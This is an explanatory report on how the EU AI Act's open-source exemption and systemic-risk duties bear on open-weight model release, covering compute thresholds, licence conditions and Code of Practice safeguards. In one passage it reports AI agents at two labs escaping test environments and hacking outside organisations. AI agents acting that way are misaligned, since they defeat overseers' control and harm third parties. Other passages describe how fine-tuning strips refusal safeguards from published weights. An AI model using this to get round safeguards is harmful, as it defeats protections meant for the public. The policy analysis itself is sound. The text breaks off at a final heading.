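# Do legal duties on AI models encourage or discourage open-weight release?

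## Open-weight release and the rules that apply to models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data, or train it to answer requests that the developer had trained it to refuse.

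Some AI laws treat open-weight models differently from closed ones. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. It exempts openly released models from some paperwork unless they are among the most capable. The most capable models face heavier duties whether or not their weights are public. The first rule seems to encourage developers to publish weights, and the second seems to give them a reason not to, at least in Europe. The wording of the Act can't show which rule, if either, affects what developers do.

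### What publishing weights means

Most people use AI models without having access to the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers run the model and return an answer. The developer can log and filter requests, close accounts, fix faults quickly or shut the model down. It can't do any of this when someone else runs a copy of the model on their own hardware.

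Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. The developer can delete the download page, but copies on private machines and mirror sites keep working, and running one requires no contact with the developer. A company that keeps its weights private this year can still publish them next year. A developer who is unsure what a new law will require therefore has some reason to wait, even if complying would probably cost little.

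EU lawmakers touched on this difference in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. In a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, they singled out providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, as able to follow up cases of misuse. When users get round a safeguard, the fix that lawmakers expect from a provider depends on how it distributed the system, such as through an open-source release.

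"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open-source". *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide from Linux Foundation Europe, quotes the Act's test for a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and may impose only conditions such as crediting the original provider and distributing further copies under comparable terms. Many downloadable models come with other terms. Meta, for example, released Llama 3 under its own Community License.

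Many software developers reserve "open source" for models whose training data and code are also public, but the Act's drafters did not. *Recital 104* notes that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, so the Act still requires providers of open models to summarise it.

### Two tiers of duties

The Act's rules for models cover general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers models released for download as well as those offered through a chatbot. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the practical test in the Commission's guidelines is whether a model was trained using more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can generate language, images or video.

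The duties fall on the provider, the company or person who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. As Osborne points out, it doesn't matter whether the provider charges for the model or where it has its offices. An American or Chinese laboratory that offers a free weight file to Europeans is therefore a provider.

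The Act has a second tier above this general one, for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 operations, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the consolidated law. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the top models, and it lists the number of users and the model's access to tools among the criteria. It can also change the threshold as technology changes.

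The table sets out the duties in *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, and in *Article 55*.

| Duty | Which models | Does the open-source exemption lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities (Article 53) | All general-purpose models | Yes, below the systemic-risk tier |
| Give information to companies that build on the model (Article 53) | All general-purpose models | Yes, below the systemic-risk tier |
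| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53) | All general-purpose models | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content (Article 53) | All general-purpose models | No |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (Article 55) | Systemic-risk models | No |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Systemic-risk models | No |
| Track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Systemic-risk models | No |
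| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack (Article 55) | Systemic-risk models | No |

To claim the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and how to use it. Osborne also notes that a provider outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it, but an open-source provider below the upper tier does not.

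Publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model does not change its provider's duties. The provider must meet the four duties in Article 53 and the four in Article 55, and must also notify the Commission while the model is still in development. Providers in either tier can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

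### Which models cross the line

Since so much turns on 10^25 operations, it helps to be able to estimate the figure for a given model. The usual rule of thumb, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies to a range of open models, is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in roughly four more operations when the training procedure works backwards to correct the error.

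Llama 3.1 405B is the largest model in the family that Meta published in July 2024. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, put it at 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25

Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 agrees, and is nearly four times the threshold. To stay under the threshold with the same number of tokens, Meta would have had to limit the model to about 107 billion parameters. With the same number of parameters, it would have had to stop training after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through.

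The 70-billion-parameter model in the same family falls below the line. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.3 × 10^24 for this one. Meta therefore released models on both sides of the line in the same month, under the same licence. *UberWeb* gives 1.7 × 10^24 for Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, and 4.8 × 10^22 for the two-billion-parameter Sarvam-1. Sarvam-1 is also below the 10^23 mark, so it probably falls outside the model rules altogether.

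A model's total parameter count can be a poor guide to its training compute. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters. For example, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token would take about 2.9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than a third of the threshold, although the model has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B.

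Estimates can also be too low. The Act counts cumulative computation, which includes the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and to reason. An estimate from the initial training alone is therefore a minimum, and if it falls just under 10^25, it is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold.

### When the duties began, and who enforces them

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, except Article 101, on fines for model providers, which started a year later. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists both dates. If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, as Llama 3.1 405B was, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

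From August 2025 to August 2026, the duties bound providers, but the European Commission could not punish a breach. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, spent that year collecting information and holding what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" (*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Most of the relevant providers of advanced models had signed the Code of Practice. Any study of releases in that period therefore covers developers who had a legal duty but faced no immediate penalty, though a developer planning ahead would have known that penalties were coming.

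The Commission has had its full powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, demand access to a model to test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power is hard to apply to open weights. A company can take a hosted model offline or stop offering a weight file in an afternoon, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

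The first test of these powers came in October 2026, and it had little to do with open weights. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report, on 14 October, that the AI Office was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open weights. The Commission sent both companies requests for information.

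On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Either way, the cases will reveal more about how the Commission treats laboratories' internal work than about how it would treat published model weights.

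The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Its main change was to give companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the law. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only Article 56, on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The two tiers, the exemption, the 10^25 presumption and the 2027 date for older models are unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, also found no suspension or deferral of the model duties. A comparison of releases before and after August 2025 therefore doesn't have to allow for a change in the duties partway through.

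### Two hypotheses and five choices

The first hypothesis is that the exemption encourages open-weight release. Below the systemic-risk tier, a developer who publishes the weights under a qualifying licence has less to document than one who keeps them private, so some undecided developers should choose to publish. The second is that duties which apply whether or not the weights are published discourage release, because a frontier developer gets no exemption for publishing and remains responsible for a model it can no longer control.

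The second hypothesis needs more support than it may seem to. A developer will publish if

benefit of publishing − legal cost if open > benefit of staying closed − legal cost if closed

The exemption lowers the legal cost of open release, which is all the first hypothesis requires, though it may not lower the cost by enough to matter. A duty that costs the same for open and closed models makes releasing any model in the EU more expensive but doesn't affect the choice between the two. A duty that applies to both deters openness in particular only if it is a heavier burden on open releases. Compliance might cost more for open weights, for example because the provider has to anticipate what strangers will do to the model. Or the cost might be the same but harder to cover because a free download brings in little revenue, leading the developer not to release the model in the EU.

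Both hypotheses could be true, because they concern different models. The exemption applies to models below the upper tier, while any deterrence would mostly affect models within it. Both could also be false if the sums involved are small compared with the commercial reasons for or against publishing.

"Release" also covers several decisions, and a rule might change one without changing the others. A developer decides whether to publish the weights at all, where to offer them, and when. The developer of a hosted service can switch on access country by country, but a weight file is easily copied across borders, so a developer who wants to stay out of the EU has to rely mainly on a geographic exclusion, a licence term that denies rights to people or companies in a named territory. A model that reaches Europe four months late is a different outcome from one that never arrives, but the two look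 identical on the day of the American launch.

Even where nobody is excluded, the exemption gives a developer a reason to replace a custom licence with a standard open-source one, which can happen without any additional models being published. A developer might also train a smaller model, or publish only the smaller models in a family, to stay under 10^25 operations. This would be hard to detect from the outside, because small models are also cheaper to train and easier for other people to run, and developers published plenty of them before the Act existed.

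A study that measures only one of these choices can easily miss an effect on another. For example, if a company publishes its weights worldwide under a licence that excludes the EU, a global count of open-weight models goes up by one, but a European start-up that obeys the licence can't use the model.

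## What the open-source exemption is worth to a developer

The exemption can encourage open release only if its benefits to a developer outweigh the burden of meeting its conditions. It removes the duty to produce the two kinds of documentation and, for a provider outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and provide a training-data summary.

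### What the exemption removes

The technical documentation is probably the most work. It covers how the provider trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations. It also includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request, but doesn't have to publish it.

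The exemption saves a provider only some of the work of documenting its model for other companies, because the provider must publish much of the same information to qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define this "information on model usage" to include the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and whatever a company needs to build the model into a product.

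Appointing an EU representative probably costs about the same for a small model as for a large one, so it is a heavier burden on a small developer.

The duties that remain may well be harder to meet than the ones the exemption removes. A copyright policy has to include finding and respecting the opt-outs of rights holders who don't want their work used for data mining. An open licence doesn't fix a developer's failure to check for opt-outs when scraping the web.

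### Which licences qualify

According to the European Commission, a licence doesn't qualify if it withholds any one of the rights to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on passing the model on
- separate commercial licences for particular uses
- extra licensing once a product passes a certain number of users

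Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, therefore lists the small Llama 3-8B as not exempt, while it lists OLMo 2, from the research institute Ai2, as exempt. Both models are below the systemic-risk tier, so the difference is due to their licences.

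A developer can forbid some dangerous uses and keep the exemption. The Commission accepts safety restrictions that are proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria. It also accepts identity checks on people who download the model, as long as these don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But a developer with a long list of prohibited uses can't be sure that the Commission would accept every item. Standard licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT avoid this uncertainty, and a developer who already uses one gives up nothing to meet this condition.

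### When the ban on charging costs more than it saves

The exemption is also unavailable to a provider who makes money from access to the model, and the Commission defines this broadly. The definition includes charging for a copy, offering the model free to academics while billing companies, requiring a support contract, and hosting the model only on a site that charges or shows advertisements. It also includes requiring personal data in exchange for a download, unless the provider uses the data solely for security.

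A company that gives its weights away can sell optional extras, such as support, plug-ins or a premium version with more features, without losing the exemption. The Commission also disregards payments between microenterprises, which in EU law are firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets.

What the ban costs therefore depends on where the developer's money comes from. For a developer who currently sells licences, the exemption is worth having only if

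documentation and representative costs saved > licence income given up

Suppose a start-up publishes its weights free for research and sells commercial licences to 20 companies at €25,000 a year each. Its licence income is €500,000. If the lifted duties would cost it €60,000 a year, qualifying for the exemption would leave it €440,000 worse off. It should keep charging and write the documents. A competitor that gives its weights away and earns its income from optional support would save the full €60,000, but it was publishing under a free licence already. The exemption changes a decision only in between, where a developer earns something from licences but less than the paperwork costs. (The figures are invented, but the gap between them would have to close a long way before the answer changed.)

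### How large the saving is

The Commission's guidelines describe the lifted duties without putting a price on them. The cost of training gives some sense of scale. The exemption matters mainly for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. Suppose that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. It then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so:

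- 10^23 operations take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost about $140,000
- 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million

If complying with the lifted duties cost $50,000 per model, it would add 36% to the smaller bill and less than 0.4% to the larger one. Counting salaries, data and failed training runs would lower both percentages. So the saving could matter a good deal to a developer training a model near the bottom of the range, and hardly at all to one near the top.

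The exemption matters even less to a firm that documents its models anyway. A company that sells to other businesses has to explain to its customers what its model can do. One that also offers closed models in the EU already needs staff who can prepare the technical file, and the Code of Practice includes a standard form for it. A European company such as France's Mistral doesn't need a representative even without the exemption. For firms like these, the exemption may save little more than the time needed to fill in the form and keep it current.

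### Whether the exemption rewards secrecy

Some critics accept that the exemption is an incentive but think it encourages the wrong thing. Paul Keller made this case in *A Frankenstein-like approach*, which the European think tank Open Future published in December 2023, days after lawmakers reached a deal on the Act. His organisation and a group of open-source developers had asked for two tiers of duties, with light documentation for every model and more for the most capable, and the deal included both. Keller thought well-run open projects would produce the basic documentation anyway, so they needed no further relief.

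Lawmakers added the exemption anyway. Keller argued that it legally allows an open model to be less well documented than a closed one, which gives a developer who wants to avoid even basic transparency "a strong incentive" to adopt an open licence while ignoring its spirit. He proposed keeping the exemption for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and dropping it for general-purpose models, but lawmakers kept it for both.

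Keller's two main claims are hard to reconcile. If the duties are as easy to meet as he believed, escaping them isn't worth much, and the exemption is a strong incentive only for a developer with something to hide. Even that developer can't use it to hide much more from the public. The technical documentation wouldn't be public anyway, and the authorities who receive it must protect trade secrets. The exemption doesn't remove the duty to publish a training-data summary.

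A secretive developer does benefit from the exemption, because regulators have no ready-made file on how it trained and tested the model. In exchange, it has to give the weights away free to anyone, including its competitors. Probably few companies would do that for secrecy alone. It seems more likely that a developer who was going to publish anyway would document the model less thoroughly. Keller's worry would then be justified, but the exemption would lower the quality of documentation without increasing the number of open models.

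### The prediction that the Act would encourage open-washing

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) surveyed the models themselves and reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking open source generative AI*. They were concerned about open-washing, which means marketing a model as open while withholding most of what went into it.

They scored each model on 14 dimensions, including its training data, source code, weights, scientific papers and licence. A model got 1 point for each open dimension, 0.5 for each partly open one and 0 for each closed one. A model whose developer published only the weights of the base and fine-tuned versions would score 2 out of 14.

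The survey covered 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open, with OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed comparisons. OLMo Instruct, BloomZ and AmberChat, all from research groups, ranked highest among the text generators. Roughly the bottom third offered little besides weights. Models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral were all in the lower ranks.

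BloomZ and Llama 2 were at opposite ends of the table. BloomZ's developers published their training code and documented their data in detail. Meta released only scripts for running Llama 2, described its training data very vaguely, and required people to request the weights through a form. Meta nonetheless called Llama 2 an "open source large language model" in its announcement.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledged that equal weighting was a choice. A ranking that gave more weight to training data would penalise some models further. More importantly, their scale and the Act's exemption use different criteria. The exemption doesn't require developers to publish training data or code, so a model with a low score can still qualify.

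They expected open-source status to become "highly attractive" because it would let a provider avoid documentation. They worried that if the licence alone decided who had that status, a company could release its weights under an approved licence and withhold the rest. They compared this to fair-trade coffee, where large companies adopted the label and then diluted its standards.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, working from a February 2024 draft, overestimated what a provider stood to gain from the exemption. They listed conformity assessments and human oversight among the burdens on general-purpose AI providers, but the Act imposes those on high-risk AI systems. They also described the training-data summary as a requirement open providers would face instead of technical documentation, though closed providers must publish the summary too.

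The Commission's 2025 guidelines have since closed one of the feared routes to the exemption, because a custom licence with commercial limits now has no prospect of qualifying. The other route, an open licence without disclosure of training data, is still available. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on its training data. On the day of the release, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of open-washing. Mistral had stated its policy publicly on its help pages, which Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

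The exemption can't explain that silence, though, because it doesn't cover the training-data summary. It may not even apply to Mistral Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, because training the model could have taken more than 10^25 operations.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the index as the successor to their survey. The August 2026 edition seems to run from most to least open, with OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus near the top and Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.3 near the bottom. So the gap they found in 2024 persists, but a ranking of models can't show whether the Act widened it.

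Other evidence suggests that the label has lost some of its appeal. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) describes a shift from "open source" to "open weight". Companies would probably have kept the older term if the exemption had made it as valuable as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected. Some users were also not misled by the label. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found members debating the missing data and code and the licence limits of "open" releases. Enthusiasts are probably the hardest audience to mislead, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary buyers.

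### Did the Act lead Meta to call Llama open source?

One version of the open-washing argument is that Meta insists on calling Llama open source partly because of the exemption. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, found this theory credible after having a language model summarise the Act's references to open source and checking the relevant passages. Willison, a software developer, offered it as a layman's guess. It remains a conjecture, and the dates give it only limited support.

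| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | EU member states agree their negotiating position on the Act |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
| July 2023 | Meta announces Llama 2 as "open source" |
| December 2023 | Lawmakers agree the Act, including the exemption for open models |
| April 2024 | Meta announces Llama 3 as "open source" |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
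| July 2025 | The Commission rules out licences with user thresholds |

Meta was using the "open source" label about five months before lawmakers agreed on the exemption. Negotiations were well under way, so it could have been anticipating the outcome, but companies were stretching the term long before then. Willison notes in an update that Meta, then called Facebook, ran into trouble in 2017 over a custom licence for its React software. Liesenfeld (2025), in *BERT*, traces open-washing of language models to Google's release of BERT in 2018. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a simpler motive, which is that firms want the reputation and users that come with open source. It also quotes the head of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objecting in 2023 that Llama 2 did not meet that definition.

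Whether a model legally counts as open source depends on its licence, not on what its developer calls it in a blog post. If Meta had wanted the exemption for its smaller models, it could have removed the user threshold from their licence. No licence would have qualified Llama 3.1 405B, because the exemption doesn't cover models in the upper tier.

The conjecture is more plausible as a claim about lobbying. Until July 2025 nobody knew how strictly the Commission would interpret "free and open-source", and a company might have hoped that widespread use of the term would lead to a looser interpretation. That could explain why Meta kept using the label after December 2023, but not why it started. Willison's post contains no evidence from inside Meta for or against the conjecture.

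### Which developers the exemption could sway

The exemption makes no difference to many people who publish weights, because they have no duties in the first place. Most of them take someone else's model and train it a little further. The Commission generally treats them as providers only if this further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Researchers and hobbyists may fall outside the Act altogether, because it excludes models developed solely for scientific research and covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It is less clear what counts as commercial activity, and *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* expects authorities to decide case by case. An open licence therefore gives a university laboratory with a company as a partner some protection, since the laboratory would have fewer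 duties to meet if the authorities decided that the release was commercial. The copyright and training-data duties would still apply, as *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns researchers.

If the exemption were persuading many developers to publish, some would presumably mention it. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4 million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes on Hugging Face, from repositories created up to September 2026, and found just over 1,500 that mentioned the Act. Some developers wrote that the Act didn't apply to them because their model wasn't general-purpose.

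That is weak evidence against an effect. Most of those repositories hold datasets, demonstrations or small adaptations that the model duties never covered, and a developer can choose Apache 2.0 for legal reasons without writing them down. Still, the evidence suggests that few publishers have the Act in mind. An earlier study that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form, and publishers hoping to rely on a licence would probably have declared it.

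The developers with the most to gain are small, based outside the EU, and training their own models below the upper tier. They have no European office and perhaps no lawyer, and they rely on grants or services rather than licence fees. The Swiss AI Initiative, which makes Apertus, fits part of this description. Its 70-billion-parameter model would stay under the upper tier's threshold of 10^25 operations unless it were trained on more than about 24 trillion tokens. But Apertus also gives people access to its training data, which makes it unlikely that the project chose openness to avoid paperwork.

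The exemption is more likely to influence a small developer who has already decided to share a model and is choosing between a research-only licence and Apache 2.0. Choosing Apache would free the developer from preparing the technical file and appointing a representative, and would let European companies use the model commercially.

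## How duties on the most capable models fall on open weights

When a model enters the systemic-risk tier, its provider loses the open-source exemption and takes on four more duties: to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The same duties apply to closed models, but they could discourage open release if they cost more to meet once the weights are public.

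The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice is the best guide to the work involved. Zacherl, who helped lead the drafting, reproduces the full text in *Code of Practice* (2025). A provider who doesn't follow the Code may face more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

Most developers will know they are in this tier before they have to decide on a release. Under the guidelines, they estimate the total computation before the main training run begins, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission if the figure exceeds 10^25 operations.

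Publication affects each duty differently:

| Duty | What changes once the weights are public | Likely effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Tests have to allow for people who retrain it | Somewhat higher |
| Assess and reduce risks | Filters, account bans and updates no longer reach every copy | Higher, and sometimes prohibitive |
| Report serious incidents | The provider has no usage logs and hears of fewer incidents | Similar or lower, with poorer reports |
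| Secure the model | Under the Code, protection of the weights ends | Lower |

### Testing a model that strangers can retrain

Under the Code, evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could. Misusers of a hosted model can usually only write prompts, from an account the developer can close, while misusers of an open model can retrain it, connect it to any tool and try as often as their hardware allows. The provider of an open model therefore has to do some retraining itself to find out what the model can do without its safeguards.

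Closed providers do much of the same work. Their evaluators also need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time for most risks, regardless of how the model will be released. The extra work for open-weight providers is mainly testing whether the safeguards withstand retraining in addition to clever prompts.

Publishing a model's weights helps a provider meet its duty to give independent evaluators free access after release, because they can download the released version. But evaluators also need the version with the fewest safeguards, which the provider may not want to publish.

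### Monitoring, correction and withdrawal

A provider must keep watching for new risks after release. Many of the Code's suggested methods work for open models: collecting user feedback, paying people who find faults, and searching forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. One suggestion, monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, applies only to models whose weights are private.

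Monitoring an open model need not be expensive, but it is less informative than monitoring a hosted one. A developer can search a hosted model's logs for a pattern such as a thousand similar requests about a pathogen, but may learn of the same activity on an open model from the news, or not at all.

It's also unclear when the monitoring ends. Under the Code, it lasts until the model's retirement from the market. A developer who deletes the official download might reasonably think this counts as retirement, but other people may go on distributing copies.

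If the risks become unacceptable, the provider must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. One of the Code's examples is adjusting the licence. Changing the licence has little effect on a model already released under Apache 2.0, because that licence is irrevocable for people who comply with it.

Since old copies stay in use, the provider of an open model has to be more confident before release. Suppose that a fault does equal harm in every month that it remains in use. The developer of a hosted model fixes it after one month, while copies of a published model stay in use for 24. For the expected harm to be equal,

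chance of missing the fault if open × 24 = chance of missing it if closed × 1

If a 5% chance is acceptable for the hosted model, the open developer has to reduce it to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, and the harm from an old model would probably fall as people moved to newer ones. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for people getting round the safeguards and for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, though it doesn't contain this formula.

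### Safeguards that users can remove

The duty to have safeguards is likely to be the hardest one to meet for developers that publish their weights. The Code requires safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them, including by retraining, and that suit the way the developer releases the model. Some of the Code's examples work much better than others on a downloaded copy.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works best because the model never learns it, although someone with enough data could teach it later. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works on ordinary users, but a determined user can train the refusals away. Checks on inputs and outputs work only if whoever runs the model leaves them on.

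Another of the Code's examples is staging access, including by not making the weights downloadable at first. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU*, a 2026 legal commentary, links this advice to Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model, which it offered to selected organisations rather than the public. The commentary lists API-only access and limits on publishing weights among the strategies the guidance suggests.

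Staging is only an example, though, and "initially" suggests a delay more than a ban. A developer could host a model for six months, study how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. That would satisfy the Code if the evidence showed that the risk was acceptable without the developer's filters.

How much the duty burdens an open developer therefore depends heavily on what the model can do. If a model has no dangerous abilities even after retraining, removing its safeguards does little harm, and the developer has little extra to do. If the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and only filters and account checks keep the risk acceptable, the same duty in effect bans open release, because a signatory that published the weights would break its commitment to proceed only when the risk is acceptable.

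### Responsibility for modified versions

Most people who modify a downloaded model don't become its provider, since few of them use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate the original computation for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Retraining it on 10 million tokens, which should be plenty to weaken its refusals, takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or roughly 500,000 times less. Someone who did this might break other laws but would probably have no duties as a provider under the Act.

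The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the Code's requirement to test against retraining supports this reading. A hosted developer would also need to foresee these effects if it lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, but it can inspect their data and refuse to run the fine-tuning.

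The original provider has a duty to assess and reduce the risks it could foresee, but it isn't automatically at fault when someone misuses a modified copy. It has to meet that duty before it knows who will modify the model, and it has no contract with most of those who do.

### Reporting serious incidents

Under the Code, a provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights within fifteen. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

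A provider who learns of fewer incidents has fewer reports to write, so this duty may take less work for an open model. Each report will be harder to complete, though. It should include the inputs that led to the harm and explain how the safeguards failed, but this information may exist only on the attacker's computer. Under the Code, the provider can report to the best of its knowledge and record what it doesn't know.

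A harder case is an incident that the provider can't properly resolve. Under the Code, resolving an incident includes taking steps to mitigate the related systemic risks. If the dangerous version is still circulating, the AI Office and the provider could disagree about whether a new release and a public warning are enough. If they aren't, the provider would keep sending updates every four weeks.

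### Protecting weights that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights considerably reduces the last duty, because signatories must protect the weights only until they publish or securely delete them. Once anyone can download the weights, there is no reason to guard them against theft.

Before that point, the provider must protect the weights from attackers including a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code's measures include encrypting the weights, recording where every copy is, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and hiring people to attack the defences. A provider that never releases the weights must protect them for as long as they exist.

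An open provider saves less than this suggests, because it still has to protect the weights during training and testing and so needs most of the same systems. It can't dismantle them on release day if it is already training the next model. A developer who publishes every model soon after finishing it would save the most.

The Code also exempts any model, open or closed, that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. A developer whose new model is weaker than the best open one therefore has no security commitment to avoid by publishing the weights. When a company publishes the weights of an unusually capable model, its competitors benefit too, because they no longer have to protect their weaker models under the Code.

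### Whether equal duties are unfair to open models

Supporters of open release can argue that these duties apply equally to open and closed models but are harder for open providers to meet. Many of the cheapest safeguards require control over the server that runs the model. A closed provider can launch with reasonable filters and improve them every week, while an open provider has to get the important decisions right before release. The end of the security duty offsets some of this disadvantage, but probably not much, and only for models about as capable as the best open ones.

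Defenders of the duties reply that they differ for open and closed models because the risks differ. The Code lists a model's release strategy and its vulnerability to the removal of safeguards among the sources of risk, and it treats irreversible harm as more characteristic of systemic risk. A rule that ignored these differences would let an open provider release a model with risks that would be unacceptable from a closed one. A closed provider's extra control also brings an extra duty to keep the weights from being stolen.

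The reply is strong when a model has a dangerous ability that people can't get elsewhere. It is weaker when people can already download an equally capable model, because withholding the new one then does little good, and publishing it lets outside researchers look for faults and build defences.

Some researchers have therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for this in 2024. Under it, anyone who claims that open models pose a particular danger would first describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then show how much risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.

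The Code tests for marginal risk in some of its rules. Its exemption from the security commitment depends only on what is already public. The Code also has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and there must be no known reason to think it materially riskier. Its provider then does not have to use independent evaluators or publish a summary of its risk report.

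This is narrower than the researchers' proposal. The reference model must itself be acceptably safe, and the provider must know enough about it to have carried out the full risk assessment. A provider can always use one of its own models, but it would struggle to use a rival's because it can learn little from the downloaded weights about how the model was trained. A provider also can't argue that a dangerous model is acceptable because someone else has already published an equally dangerous one.

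That restriction makes sense because if each release can be slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can rise a long way without any single developer adding much. If each release increases the risk by 5%, it roughly doubles after 14 releases. To prevent this, a marginal-risk test needs a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk, but a fixed baseline becomes less realistic as more capable models spread.

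### The incentive to stay below 10^25

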